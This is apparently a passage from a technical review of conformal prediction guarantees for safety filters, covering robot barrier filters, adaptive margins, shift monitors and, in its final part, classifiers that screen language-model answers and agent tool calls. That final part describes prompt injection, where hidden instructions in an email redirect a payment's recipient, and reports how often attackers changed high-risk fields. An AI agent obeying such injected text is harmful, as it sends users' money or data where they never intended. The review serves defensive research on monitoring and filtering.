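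If τ is large enough, the average loss stays within α at every step, with a single confidence level for the whole sequence. The procedure also stops only when the loss is close to α, so the final threshold is not needlessly strict. Its assumption is weaker than the barrier method's because it limits the 1-Wasserstein distance between the loss distributions under two thresholds, rather than the change in every single run. But Li and colleagues concede that the true sensitivity is typically unknown, and advise using knowledge of the application to choose a high enough τ.

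They tested the procedure on simulated credit applications. A model estimated each applicant's probability of serious delinquency, and the bank automatically approved those below a cut-off. Applicants could lower their estimated probability by 0.3 if that was enough to get them approved. Half the applicants in the dataset became delinquent, and the aim was to keep automatic approvals that ended in delinquency below 30 per cent of all applications. They found that the sensitivity was at most 1.38. With τ = 1.38, the first step can cover at most 0.3/1.38, or 22 per cent, of the threshold's range, however good the data look. The loss stayed within the limit for every τ at or above the true sensitivity and for some values below it, such as 0.5, which suggests that the guard term is often conservative.

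In this simulation the applicants respond immediately, and only to the current threshold. But people who regularly use a corridor may take weeks to learn that a robot has become bolder. Journeys recorded in the first days after a change would show fewer near misses than the change will eventually produce, and the engineer would loosen the margin again before its effect had appeared.

### Limiting the change of policy

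A robot's designer cannot know in advance how the world will respond to a new policy, but does know how often the policy chooses each action. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use this in *Conformal Policy Control*. They start with a safe policy and a new, untested one optimised for performance. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the safe one. Reweighting the safe policy's recordings by this ratio gives an estimate of the new policy's risk. Unlike the ratios for a change in pedestrians, this ratio does not have to be estimated.

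For example, suppose a robot's current safe policy waits in 90 per cent of encounters with a pedestrian and passes in the other 10 per cent. One pass in five comes too close, so the risk is 2 per cent. The optimised policy passes in 90 per cent of encounters, which would raise the risk to 18 per cent. If the tolerance is 5 per cent, the robot can pass in 25 per cent of encounters, or 2.5 times as often as before. The method applies this limit by drawing actions from the optimised policy and rejecting some at random, so that no action becomes too much more likely than it was under the safe policy.

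The engineer has to choose the limit using a finite set of recordings, so the estimated risk at some limits may be too low by chance. Choosing the boldest limit that looks safe would favour those limits. Prinster and colleagues therefore search outwards from the safe policy and require every limit along the way to satisfy the tolerance, with an added correction for the finite sample. They tested the method on medical question answering, active learning (in which an algorithm chooses its own training examples) and the design of biological molecules. In molecule design, moderate risk control sometimes improved the results because the algorithm wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible designs.

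This approach needs neither κ nor τ, but it has two drawbacks for a filter on a robot. First, the safe policy must sometimes take the actions that the new policy is likely to take. A barrier filter always applies the same input in the same state, so its likelihood ratio to another such policy is usually zero or infinite. In the worked example, the calibration policy only applied −0.3, so no finite limit on the ratio would allow the filter's positive inputs. Second, even with random policies, the ratio for a whole run is the product of the ratios for its steps. If the new policy is 10 per cent more likely to take each of 50 actions, the ratio is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and a single recording can dominate the estimate.

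The method also assumes a stationary environment, in which the same action in the same situation always has the same distribution of outcomes. It still applies when a robot starts to pass more often, as long as the people around it behave as before. If they notice the change and begin to walk differently, the figure of one pass in five may no longer be correct.

### Testing the finished filter

The simplest way to avoid this circularity is to stop changing the filter before testing it. The engineer computes a margin by any method, then runs new trials with that margin fixed. The trials use the same policy as deployment, so the policy causes no shift between the two as long as people's behaviour has settled. The engineer can then count unsafe runs without having to bound the model error, the policy change or the sensitivity.

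After 59 independent trials without a failure, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. If one trial fails, the same confidence requires 93 trials. In the maze test, each of the three margins had no collisions in 500 evaluation runs. At 95 per cent confidence, this puts each margin's collision rate below 0.6 per cent, or all three rates below 0.8 per cent at once. These runs support a stronger claim about collisions than the robust rule's 90 per cent guarantee, without assuming that κ is 0.3. The same bound applies to the filter that the engineer calibrated only once.

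The trials must come after the last change, and each new attempt after a failed test is another chance to pass by luck. Allowing up to ten attempts means dividing the 5 per cent error allowance among them, which raises the number of failure-free trials required from 59 to 104 per attempt.

Someone also has to run an uncertified filter to obtain the trials. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but the result depends on how well the simulator reproduces people's reactions. On a real robot, a failed trial can injure someone. The robust update rule and performative risk control can bound the risk of a new policy before its first run if their sensitivity limits are correct. An engineer can combine the approaches by moving towards the final margin in small, guarded steps and then testing the result with fresh trials. Even then, a week of trials in the corridor covers only the habits people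 have formed by the end of that week.

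## Can a filter recalibrate itself or detect a shift while it runs?

A deployed robot can check each prediction one second later, when it sees where the pedestrian went. These outcomes reflect current conditions, including habits that people formed after the last trial. A filter can use the outcomes to adjust its margin as it runs. It can also check for signs that conditions have changed and, if it finds them, hand control to a backup policy.

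### Adjusting the margin after each miss

The best-known rule for adjusting the margin is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. It replaces the fixed miscoverage rate α with a working rate αₜ that changes at every step t. The filter computes a conformal margin from αₜ and then observes whether the true prediction error exceeded it. Let missₜ be 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. The next working rate is

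αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − missₜ)

where η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.045 and each success raises it by 0.005. These changes cancel out if one step in ten is a miss.

Suppose the engineer's robot starts with α₁ = 0.1 and the 99 recorded errors. Its first margin is the 90th smallest error, say 0.22 m. After one miss, the working rate is 0.055 and the margin is the 95th smallest error, 0.30 m. After a second miss in a row, the rate is 0.01 and the margin is the largest recorded error, 0.90 m. A third miss makes the rate negative and the margin infinite, so the robot stops. The margin stays infinite for nine steps while the rate recovers. Gibbs and Candès also let the engineer replace old errors in the list with recent ones.

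The long-run guarantee follows from simple arithmetic:

1. If αₜ is negative, the margin is infinite, so a miss is impossible and the rate rises. One step lowers the rate by less than η, so it can never fall below −η.
2. If αₜ is above 1, the rule sets the margin to minus infinity. Every outcome then counts as a miss and the rate falls, so it can never exceed 1 + η.
3. Adding up the changes over T steps gives αₜ at the end minus α₁, which equals η · (Tα − number of misses).
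4. Steps 1 and 2 limit the left-hand side, so the number of misses cannot be far from Tα.

Dividing by ηT gives the bound

|miss rate over T steps − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η)/(ηT)

With α₁ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the right-hand side is 19/T. The miss rate may therefore differ from its target by up to 19 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.9 points after 1,000. Most of this allowance is for too few misses, which is harmless. Too many misses would be dangerous, but by the same argument the number of misses exceeds Tα by at most (α₁ + η)/η, which is 3, so the robot can have at most 13 misses in its first 100 steps and 103 in its first 1,000.

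The proof makes no assumption about where the errors come from, so the bound holds even if a café opens, people learn to exploit the robot's caution, or someone chooses every movement to defeat the predictor. The engineer doesn't need an ambiguity radius, a likelihood ratio or a limit on how strongly people react to the robot.

Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on forecasts of stock-market volatility with a target coverage of 90 per cent. Coverage over two-year windows stayed close to the target, even for stocks where a fixed α failed badly, such as Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. This is much better than their theorem guarantees, since with their step size of 0.005 the two-sided bound is still 18 percentage points after 1,000 trading days.

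### What a long-run average leaves open

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. A rule that ignored the data and used an infinite margin on nine of every ten steps and a negative margin on the tenth would also miss exactly 10 per cent of the time, so the bound alone doesn't show that the margin suits the situation.

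Misses can also come in a burst. Suppose everyone near the robot stands still for 18 seconds, the predictor is right every time, and the filter updates ten times a second. After 180 successes, the working rate has risen from 0.1 to 1 and the margin has shrunk to zero. If people then start to move unpredictably, the filter can miss 23 times in a row before its margin becomes infinite. The robot then has too little clearance for 2.3 seconds, although the average miss rate since the start still meets the bound.

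The engineer can prevent such long bursts by capping the working rate at its initial value. The limit on excess misses still holds, because the cap can only widen the margin. The limit now also applies to any stretch of the run, so any W consecutive steps contain at most 0.1W + 3 misses. However, the robot keeps a wider margin than it needs when people are easy to predict.

The rule also needs quick feedback. The outcome of a one-second prediction arrives ten steps later, so the filter makes ten more predictions before it can react to the first miss. If the pedestrian leaves the camera's view, the outcome never arrives. Some scores depend on the robot's action, and when the filter blocks an action, it doesn't observe what that action would have done.

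A correct average miss rate offers little protection if one miss can end the run. The bound allows a miss at each of the first three steps, and if the third leads to a collision with a person, later successes cannot make up for it. The proof also relies on an infinite margin to prevent further misses. A corridor robot can respond to such a margin by stopping, but a car at 20 m/s cannot stop at once.

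### Adaptive conformal filtering

Huriot and colleagues apply the update rule to filters that rely on a learned safety value. Their method, adaptive conformal filtering (ACoFi), replaces the fixed threshold ε with one that depends on recent errors in that value. One network condenses the camera images into a short list of numbers, y. Another network, Q(y, u), predicts the safety value of taking action u, and V(y) is the value of the best available action.

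After the action, the car observes its new situation y′, and the filter computes a better-informed value:

R = (1 − γ) · ℓ(y) + γ · min(ℓ(y), V(y′))

Here ℓ(y) is the clearance before the action and γ is a discount factor, 0.98 in the experiments. The nonconformity score is the amount by which the first prediction was too optimistic:

S = max(Q(y, u) − R, 0)

The filter collects these scores during the run and uses αₜ to choose a quantile q of them. It accepts a proposed action if

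Q(y, u) ≥ q + γε + (1 − γ) · ℓ(y)

and otherwise switches to the policy that is safest according to the network. If the prediction is too optimistic by at most q, this inequality ensures that R ≥ γε + (1 − γ) · ℓ(y). By its definition, R is at most (1 − γ) · ℓ(y) + γV(y′), so V(y′) must be at least ε.

For example, if ε = 0.1, ℓ(y) = 2 and q = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.098 + 0.04, or about 0.64. An action with a predicted value of 0.4 would pass the fixed threshold of 0.1 but fails this one.

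The theorem guarantees that, in the long run, the overestimate stays within q in at least a fraction 1 − α of steps. The proposed controller's actions therefore lead to safety values below ε in at most a fraction α of all steps. The paper also claims that at least a fraction 1 − α of the proposed controller's steps meet the limit, but this does not follow. If the safe policy is in control 40 per cent of the time and α is 0.2, violations could make up a third of the proposed controller's steps.

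The first test used a Dubins car, a simple model of a car that moves forward and steers. The controller steered straight for the goal without regard to two obstacles. Huriot and colleagues set α = 0.2 and averaged 16 runs of about 605 steps for each scenario:

| Disturbance | Steps at or below ε, fixed threshold | Steps at or below ε, ACoFi | Steps under safe policy, fixed threshold | Steps under safe policy, ACoFi |
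|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Speed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Steering | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

ACoFi had fewer violations in every scenario, and every car reached its goal five times. But it also used the safe policy more often, and a higher fixed threshold might have done the same. The theorem doesn't account for the low counts either, because with αₜ starting at 0.2, its bound would allow about 126 violations in a run of this length.

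The second test, from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, required a simulated car to find goals among fixed hazards and movable cubes using only images. The averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps were as follows:

| Filter | Steps with a negative safety value | Steps under safe policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | None | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
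| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

With α = 0.2, ACoFi used the safe policy slightly less than the fixed-threshold filter did and had about a quarter as many violations, which is better evidence for adapting the threshold. With either filter, though, the car reached only about a fifth as many goals as it did without one.

All these violations concern the learned safety value, because ACoFi gets its feedback from that value. R comes largely from the same network as the prediction it corrects. Suppose the training data included no glass doors and the network treats one as open space. As the car approaches the door, the values before and after each step are both high and agree. The score is zero, the working rate rises and the margin shrinks, so the filter becomes less cautious. An independent measurement of the clearance ℓ(y), such as a sonar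 reading, would help, but in training the simulator supplied it.

Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee and assume that errors in the learned value go together with changes in actual safety. This is plausible for a steering disturbance, which puts the car somewhere other than where the network predicted, but much less plausible for an obstacle that the network cannot recognise. Without collision counts, the experiments cannot show how well the assumption held.

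### Adjusting decisions instead of margins

A filter can avoid this dependence on a learned value if it measures its actual losses. In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) adjust a variable λ that makes the robot's decisions bolder as it increases. After each decision the robot observes a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 if it came within 0.5 m of somebody, and updates the variable:

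λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(α − lossₜ)

A large loss makes the next decision more cautious. A wrong prediction about a pedestrian on the far side of the square would change a margin on the predictions, but it doesn't change the variable that sets this level of caution, because it causes no loss.

The guarantee requires the robot's decisions to be "eventually safe". There must be a setting λ_safe such that, if λ stays at or below it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is no more than α. The K steps allow for braking or turning away. The average loss after t steps is then at most

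α + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t

If λ starts 0.5 above the safe setting, with η = 0.05 and K = 20, the robot may have 30 more losses than its target allows. For prediction margins, the assumption is true with K = 1, since an infinite margin always covers the outcome. It may be false for a robot in a crowd, because even the most cautious policy cannot stop people from walking into the robot.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on a video of pedestrians from the Stanford Drone Dataset. They compared it with a 2023 motion planner by Dixit and colleagues. That planner uses adaptive conformal inference to draw a region around each pedestrian's predicted position, then plans a path outside these regions. It took 25 to 27 seconds to cross the scene and collided with someone at all three step sizes tested. Sometimes the regions grew too slowly for the robot to swerve. At other times they left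 no free path, so the robot stood still and a pedestrian ran into it.

The conformal controller crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision at its three larger step sizes, but collided at the smallest. The test used one scene, with one start and one goal, so it illustrates the freezing problem but can't give a reliable collision rate. The loss was also a poor measure of safety. The controller aimed to stay at least 2 m from the nearest person on average, but a planner that ignored people averaged 4.1 m and still hit someone.

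Huriot and Sibai's earlier paper, *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024), combines the same update with control barrier functions. Its bound has the same form and also requires cautious settings to become safe within K steps.

In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) use an adaptive margin to decide when to switch between a fast policy and a safe one. They adjust the margin q itself instead of a working rate, raising it after a miss and lowering it slightly otherwise. If scores cannot exceed B, the miss rate over any W consecutive steps is at most

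α + (B + η)/(ηW)

When η is a tenth of B, similar to the paper's step size, the theorem allows up to 11 extra misses in any window. It therefore limits bursts of misses, but 11 can be too many for a car.

Their version of "eventually safe" requires that, after enough prediction errors, the policy bring the robot into situations where errors are rarer, for example by slowing down. They say their switching policy satisfies this by design, but it does so only if the safe policy makes the world easier to predict. They also point out that the robot must be able to check its forecasts against what happened soon after making them.

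In the highway simulation, a car drove at no less than 20 m/s among 50 others for 40 seconds or until it crashed. Both policies were trained at speeds of up to 30 m/s, and then the limit was raised to 50 m/s. The fast policy drove at 36 m/s and lasted an average of 13.3 seconds, while the switching policy drove at 25 m/s and lasted 34.9 seconds. At a limit of 40 m/s, the switching policy also drove faster than a version that switched based on the prediction alone, at the same collision frequency. The adaptive margin therefore added useful information, but some cars still crashed.

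### Detecting a shift from the errors

Adaptive methods keep operating through a shift. A monitor instead raises an alarm, after which the filter can switch to its backup policy or the engineer can recalibrate it. If the monitor watches prediction errors, it can use a conformal test martingale, which works like a series of fair bets against exchangeability:

1. The monitor ranks each new error among all the errors so far. Under exchangeability every rank is equally likely, whatever the earlier ranks were.
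2. It starts with a stake of 1. For each new error, it multiplies the stake by 3 if the error is among the largest 10 per cent and by 7/9 otherwise. Under exchangeability the average factor is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the bet is fair.
3. It raises an alarm if the stake reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, a series of fair bets that starts at 1 reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20, however long it continues.

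The engineer can therefore check the stake after every pedestrian without increasing the 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Suppose there are 999 calibration recordings, and the proportion of new errors as large as the top 10 per cent of calibration errors rises to 30 per cent. The monitor then typically raises an alarm after about 20 pedestrians. If the proportion rises only to 15 per cent, the stake usually shrinks, because the many small losses outweigh the occasional tripling, and the monitor will probably never raise an alarm. A smaller bet would detect the change, but more slowly.

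The monitor can also miss a gradual shift, because the new errors join the group that later errors are ranked against. A shift that leaves the errors unchanged, such as people taking off their winter coats, doesn't raise an alarm, and no alarm is needed. WATCH, a method Prinster and colleagues published in 2025, weights the ranks so that the monitor can adapt to a mild covariate shift and raise an alarm only for changes that reweighting cannot handle.

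*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) gives a similar false-alarm guarantee for a different signal. Its monitor tests during operation whether a learned barrier certificate, a function meant to prove that a controller is safe, matches the system's behaviour. In simulations of two systems, with 1,000 starting states, 1,000 runs from each and up to 400 steps per run, alarm rates were consistent with the 5 per cent limit when the certificate was valid. The guarantee does not cover how quickly the monitor detects an invalid certificate.

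Each recalibration after an alarm adds another chance of error, as does each repeated test of a finished filter. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which studies document retrieval for language models, shows that if each calibration has a 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails approaches certainty as calibrations accumulate. The engineer can prevent this by dividing a fixed total failure probability among the calibrations.

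### Reacting to unfamiliar inputs

A monitor of prediction errors needs outcomes, which arrive late or not at all. Another kind of monitor estimates how much the inputs differ from the network's training data. A common signal is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to differ more on inputs unlike the training data.

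UNISafe, a 2025 method by Seo and colleagues, uses such an uncertainty signal to steer a robot away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them, instead of raising an alarm once it is there. As Huriot and colleagues describe it, the method calibrates an uncertainty threshold by conformal prediction before deployment, then adds every situation above the threshold to the set of failures that the filter must avoid. Huriot and colleagues object that this can be too cautious, because unfamiliar situations are often harmless. A situation that looks familiar but unfolds differently, such as a pedestrian about to turn into the new café, stays below the threshold.

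*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) continuously widens a barrier filter's margin as uncertainty rises. The method first finds the largest ratio of actual error to uncertainty in calibration data from familiar conditions, after discarding cases with unusually high or low uncertainty. During operation, it multiplies this ratio by the current uncertainty to set the margin. If the ratio is 0.5 m per unit and uncertainty rises from 0.4 to 2, the margin grows from 0.2 to 1.0 m. The filter needs no true outcomes or estimate of the shift while it runs.

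In their first test, a network estimated a small car's distance and direction to an obstacle from lidar scans. They trained it on circles with a radius of 0.1 to 0.5 m and tested it on squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m. They ran 1,000 trials with each filter, using either an ensemble or SCOD, a cheaper method that adds an uncertainty score to a single trained network:

| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
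|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ATOM-CBF with an ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

SCOD removed the collisions and helped more cars reach the goal. The ensemble was slightly better at recognising unfamiliar scans, but its uncertainty rose so much that two-thirds of the cars got stuck. A filter's performance therefore depends on the size of the uncertainty estimate as well as on how accurately it detects unfamiliar scans.

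The true error in distance fell within the SCOD margin only 21 per cent of the time. The cars still avoided collisions, but the margin does not bound the error, and the method has no stated probability of safety. The method was also sensitive to tuning. When Yun and Azizan kept nearly all the calibration cases instead of discarding the unusual ones, only 28 per cent of cars reached the goal.

In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot faced a cube in fog after training with a sphere in clear air. The robot collided in 97 of 100 trials with the ordinary filter and in none with ATOM-CBF. It had no goal to reach, so the test did not measure how much the extra caution reduced its mobility. Both tests used a single stationary obstacle and depended on a detector that recognised the change almost perfectly. If the models in an ensemble all give the same wrong answer, uncertainty stays low and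 the margin stays small.

Other designs switch to a fallback controller when the input looks unfamiliar. Yun and Azizan cite as an example a method by Contreras and colleagues that uses conformal prediction with an ensemble of neural networks. Yun and Azizan object that fallback methods can fail if the robot cannot avoid the unfamiliar situation or switches too late.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

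An alarm can prevent a failure only if it comes before the recovery deadline, the last moment at which the backup policy can still keep the system safe. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 40 m away and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 25 m to stop, so it must start braking within 0.75 seconds. A monitor that updates 20 times a second has 15 steps to detect the problem. A test martingale that needs 20 new outcomes would raise the alarm too late for this car, although it might still protect the next one.

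*RESCUE* (2026) measured this problem for vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into a robot's movements. It estimated the latest point at which an intervention could still have saved a failing run, as well as checking whether a monitor recognised the failure. In one test condition, every monitor raised its alarm after that point in more than half of the runs where both the point and the alarm time could be determined. The chance of recovery often ended early, so slow detection doesn't explain all of these late alarms. But even a monitor that eventually recognises nearly every failure may prevent few of them.

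In the same study, a monitor tuned to raise false alarms in 5 per cent of validation runs did so in 26.5 per cent of test runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates its alarm threshold by conformal prediction on successful runs and notes that its false-alarm guarantee requires exchangeability. Exchangeability holds only approximately when the robot attempts a new task, so the shift that the threshold is meant to detect can also make the threshold unreliable.

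### Harmless shifts and harmful ones

*Monitor and Recover* (2025) argues for monitoring safety directly because a distribution shift doesn't always lead to failure. A filter that reacts to every shift would often stop for changes that don't affect it. One monitor that tracks safety directly applies adaptive conformal prediction to a robustness value like the one in the F-16 example.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) provides clear evidence of the difference. It covers eight classification tasks from one supply-chain dataset, such as predicting payment terms or an order's shipping point. Lee trained models on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and tested them on later orders. The same events affected all eight tasks, and each task had more than 35,000 calibration cases, so small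 samples cannot explain the results.

Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points in the least affected task and by 77 points, from 91 to 14 per cent, in the most affected, payment terms. Three standard tests for distribution shift detected a change in all eight tasks, but the strength of their signals was almost unrelated to how much coverage fell, with correlations of at most 0.19. An engineer could not have relied on these tests to decide which models to stop using.

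Lee found that a better warning sign was the share of a model's total feature importance that belongs to its most important input. In two of the three worst tasks, this input was a document number, and almost none of the numbers in the later data had appeared in training. Across 16 tasks from nine fields, the correlation between this share and the loss of coverage was 0.85. The engineer can compute the share before deployment. Five of the eight supply-chain tasks had a share above Lee's proposed limit of 40 per cent. Three of these lost more than 70 percentage points of coverage, one lost 18.5 and one lost almost nothing.

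Adaptive conformal inference raised coverage by 48 to 72 points in the three worst tasks, restoring much of what had been lost. But in a task with 459 possible labels, its prediction sets grew to include 74 to 89 per cent of them. A filter with such large sets would have to treat almost every outcome as possible and block nearly everything. Retraining every quarter raised coverage by 19 points in one of the three tasks, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

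The warning sign works best for gradient-boosted decision trees, a type of model common for tabular data. For a neural network, its correlation with coverage loss was 0.43 and not statistically significant. Lee suggests that neural networks can fail through many inputs at once rather than one, which limits the method's use for robots that use cameras to see.

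## Do these guarantees hold for filters on language-model outputs and tool calls?

A filter on a language model usually consists of a classifier and a threshold. The classifier scores each prompt, answer or proposed tool call, and the threshold determines whether it passes. A tool call is a structured command, such as one to send an email or make a payment. If a tool call doesn't pass, the filter can block it, replace part of it or ask a person. The threshold works like the robot's margin, since a stricter threshold lets fewer harmful cases through but also blocks more harmless ones.

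The mathematics is the same as for a robot, and the guarantee holds if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. That assumption is harder to defend for language-model filters because operators often change models and prompts, and some users try to defeat the filter.

### Conformal risk control

A conformal margin limits how often an error exceeds the margin. The operator of a language-model filter may instead want to limit a loss, such as the money an agent sends to the wrong account. Conformal risk control, developed by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, sets the threshold so that the expected loss on a new case is at most α. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, state the rule as follows. Let λ be the strictness of the filter and Lᵢ(λ) the loss on calibration case i, which must lie between 0 and B. The operator chooses the smallest λ for which

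(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The loss must be monotone, meaning that a stricter filter never increases it.

Suppose the operator has 199 labelled tool calls and α = 0.02. The classifier gives each call a safety score, and the filter passes calls that score above λ. The loss is 1 if a harmful call passes and 0 otherwise, so the maximum loss B is 1. The total loss on the calibration set can then be at most 0.02 × 200 − 1 = 3. If the four highest-scoring harmful calls score 0.93, 0.88, 0.81 and 0.74, the threshold is 0.74, and exactly three of them pass. If the loss is instead the amount of money misdirected, with payments of at most $1,000 and a budget of $20 per call, the misdirected payments that the filter passes in the calibration set can total at most $3,000.

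The proof resembles the rank argument. If the operator also knew the loss of the new call, they could choose the smallest λ at which the average of all 200 losses is at most α. By exchangeability, the expected loss of the new call at that λ would also be at most α. The actual rule assumes that the new call has the largest possible loss, B, so its threshold is at least as strict. Because the loss is monotone, a stricter threshold cannot increase it, and the expected loss under the actual rule is also at most α.

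Some natural measures of risk are not monotone. Suppose a filter passes 100 calls, five of them harmful. If a stricter threshold blocks 59 of the harmless calls and one of the harmful ones, the harmful share of passed calls rises from 5 to 10 per cent. The rule therefore limits harmful passes as a share of all calls, not of those that pass. A filter that passes one call in ten could meet a limit of 5 per cent even if half of the calls it passed were harmful.

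### Separate thresholds for parts of a tool call

An agent that pays an invoice has to read the amount from an email, but the email may contain hidden instructions to pay a different account, an attack known as prompt injection. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) argue that a filter should check each field of a tool call separately, because outside text may legitimately shape the body of an email but should never determine a recipient or a password.

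One method assigns each field in a tool call a role, such as target, credential, command or content, and uses conformal risk control to set a threshold for each role. A field's score is its similarity to untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's request. A violation occurs if the filter allows a field that untrusted text has changed against the user's intent.

A single limit for all fields can hide failures in rare ones. Targets make up about 12 per cent of fields in their data, so an overall limit of 1 per cent would allow violations in about 8 per cent of targets. In one test with an overall limit of 10 per cent, the filter let through every attacked target, yet only 2.9 per cent of all fields were violations.

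Calibrating separately for each role requires enough data for every role, just as calibrating separately for children in a corridor requires enough data on children. A limit of 1 per cent requires at least 99 calibration fields for a role. Credentials had at most 22, so the team pooled them with targets and commands. The guarantee therefore covers the pool as a whole, not credentials alone.

The team tested the method on recorded runs of six language models from 2024 and 2025 under prompt-injection attacks. Without a defence, attackers changed a high-risk field in 39.7 per cent of attacked runs, and the agents completed 35.1 per cent of their tasks. The role thresholds stopped all the attacks but altered or blocked 30.6 per cent of harmless fields. Task completion fell to 9.9 per cent when the filter rejected suspicious calls and to 25.2 per cent when it restored trusted values. These figures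 are estimates from recordings, so the agents could not try something else after a rejection.

### Thresholds under new attacks and new tools

Rahman and colleagues also kept the thresholds fixed while they changed the model or the type of attack. In eight such conditions, the role thresholds always met the 2 per cent limit for targets, with or without the conformal correction. A single threshold met the limit in only 57.5 per cent of cases with conformal calibration and 65.6 per cent without it. The robustness therefore came from separating the roles, not from the conformal method.

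A harder test used tools that were absent from the calibration data. The team calibrated on three of four groups of tools (banking, office work, Slack and travel) and tested on the fourth, which gave 24 combinations of model and tool group:

| Thresholds | Combinations within the 2% limit | Worst violation rate | Harmless fields altered or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, no conformal correction | 14 | 5.8% | 9.3% |
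| Single, conformal | 12 | 5.0% | 38.6% |
| By role, no conformal correction | 19 | 3.8% | 33.0% |
| By role, conformal | 24 | 1.5% | 42.2% |

The conformal role thresholds did best but also intervened most often. Frequent intervention alone does not explain their success, since the single conformal threshold intervened almost as often and failed in half of the combinations. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that the result is empirical, because the guarantee does not extend to tools outside the calibration data.

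For a frozen threshold, they use the bound that the expected loss rises by at most the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions. When they added increasing noise to the detector's scores, violations correlated only weakly with this distance (0.19 for a single threshold and 0.10 for role thresholds). They report that the role thresholds exceeded the 2 per cent limit at a distance of about 0.41, where the bound allows violations of up to 43 per cent. That crossing point is uncertain, because in a related test in the same paper the role thresholds kept violations between 0.5 and 1.0 per cent at all nine noise levels. Recalibrating at every level kept violations between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent.

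The team suggests measuring the distance during operation and recalibrating when it approaches the crossing point. This saves labelling effort while the shift is small, but the bound concerns the joint distribution of scores and violations, and an operator without labels sees only the scores. If a new attack produces violations that score like harmless fields, the scores may hardly change while the violation rate rises.

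### A change of prompt

Even a change in the instructions given to a model can invalidate a threshold. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) calibrated a rule that lets a model answer a multiple-choice science question only if it is sufficiently confident. The rule uses a threshold in the same way a safety filter does. They set a 10 per cent limit on the share of answered questions that the model got wrong. Since this share is not monotone in the threshold, they used a high-probability bound on it instead of the expected-loss rule.

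They then changed only the prompt template for one model, Qwen3-4B:

| Template | Wrong answers, old threshold | Questions answered, old threshold | Wrong answers, recalibrated | Questions answered, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7.3% | 86.9% | 7.3% | 86.9% |
| Formal wording | 7.8% | 90.0% | 7.8% | 90.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 20.3% | 67.4% | 6.7% | 36.0% |

Formal wording did no harm, but asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the error rate to twice the limit. Recalibration brought the error rate back within the limit but almost halved the share of questions answered. Salem and colleagues attribute the failure to reasoning prompts, which they say make the model less confident even when it is right. That would explain why it answered fewer questions, but not why more of its answers were wrong. The confidence score must also have become worse at separating right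 answers from wrong ones, or the model must have become less accurate.

The team also calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a set in which half were hard. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in 47 per cent of 500 trials with Qwen3-4B and 32 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B. With separate thresholds for the three difficulty levels, it never exceeded the limit for either model. Gemma-3-4B's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, and its error rate still exceeded the limit in 11 per cent of trials with separate thresholds.

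The 47 per cent figure includes some failures that the shift did not cause. The bound should fail in at most 5 per cent of calibrations, but the single threshold exceeded the limit in 11 per cent of trials with Qwen3-4B even without a shift. Sampling error in the test questions probably explains some of these cases. The method also picks the best of 100 candidate thresholds without correcting for that selection, which is another likely cause.

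### Detecting a shift in a safety classifier

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that needs no labels. It compares the distribution of the last 100 or 200 classifier scores with a reference from the start of the stream, and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. The 800 test configurations combined four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from a different source.

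The monitor succeeded in 694 configurations (86.8 per cent), meaning that it raised its first alarm after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream without a change. It never missed a shift entirely, so all 106 failures were early or false alarms. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with the shorter window and 45.6 with the longer one.

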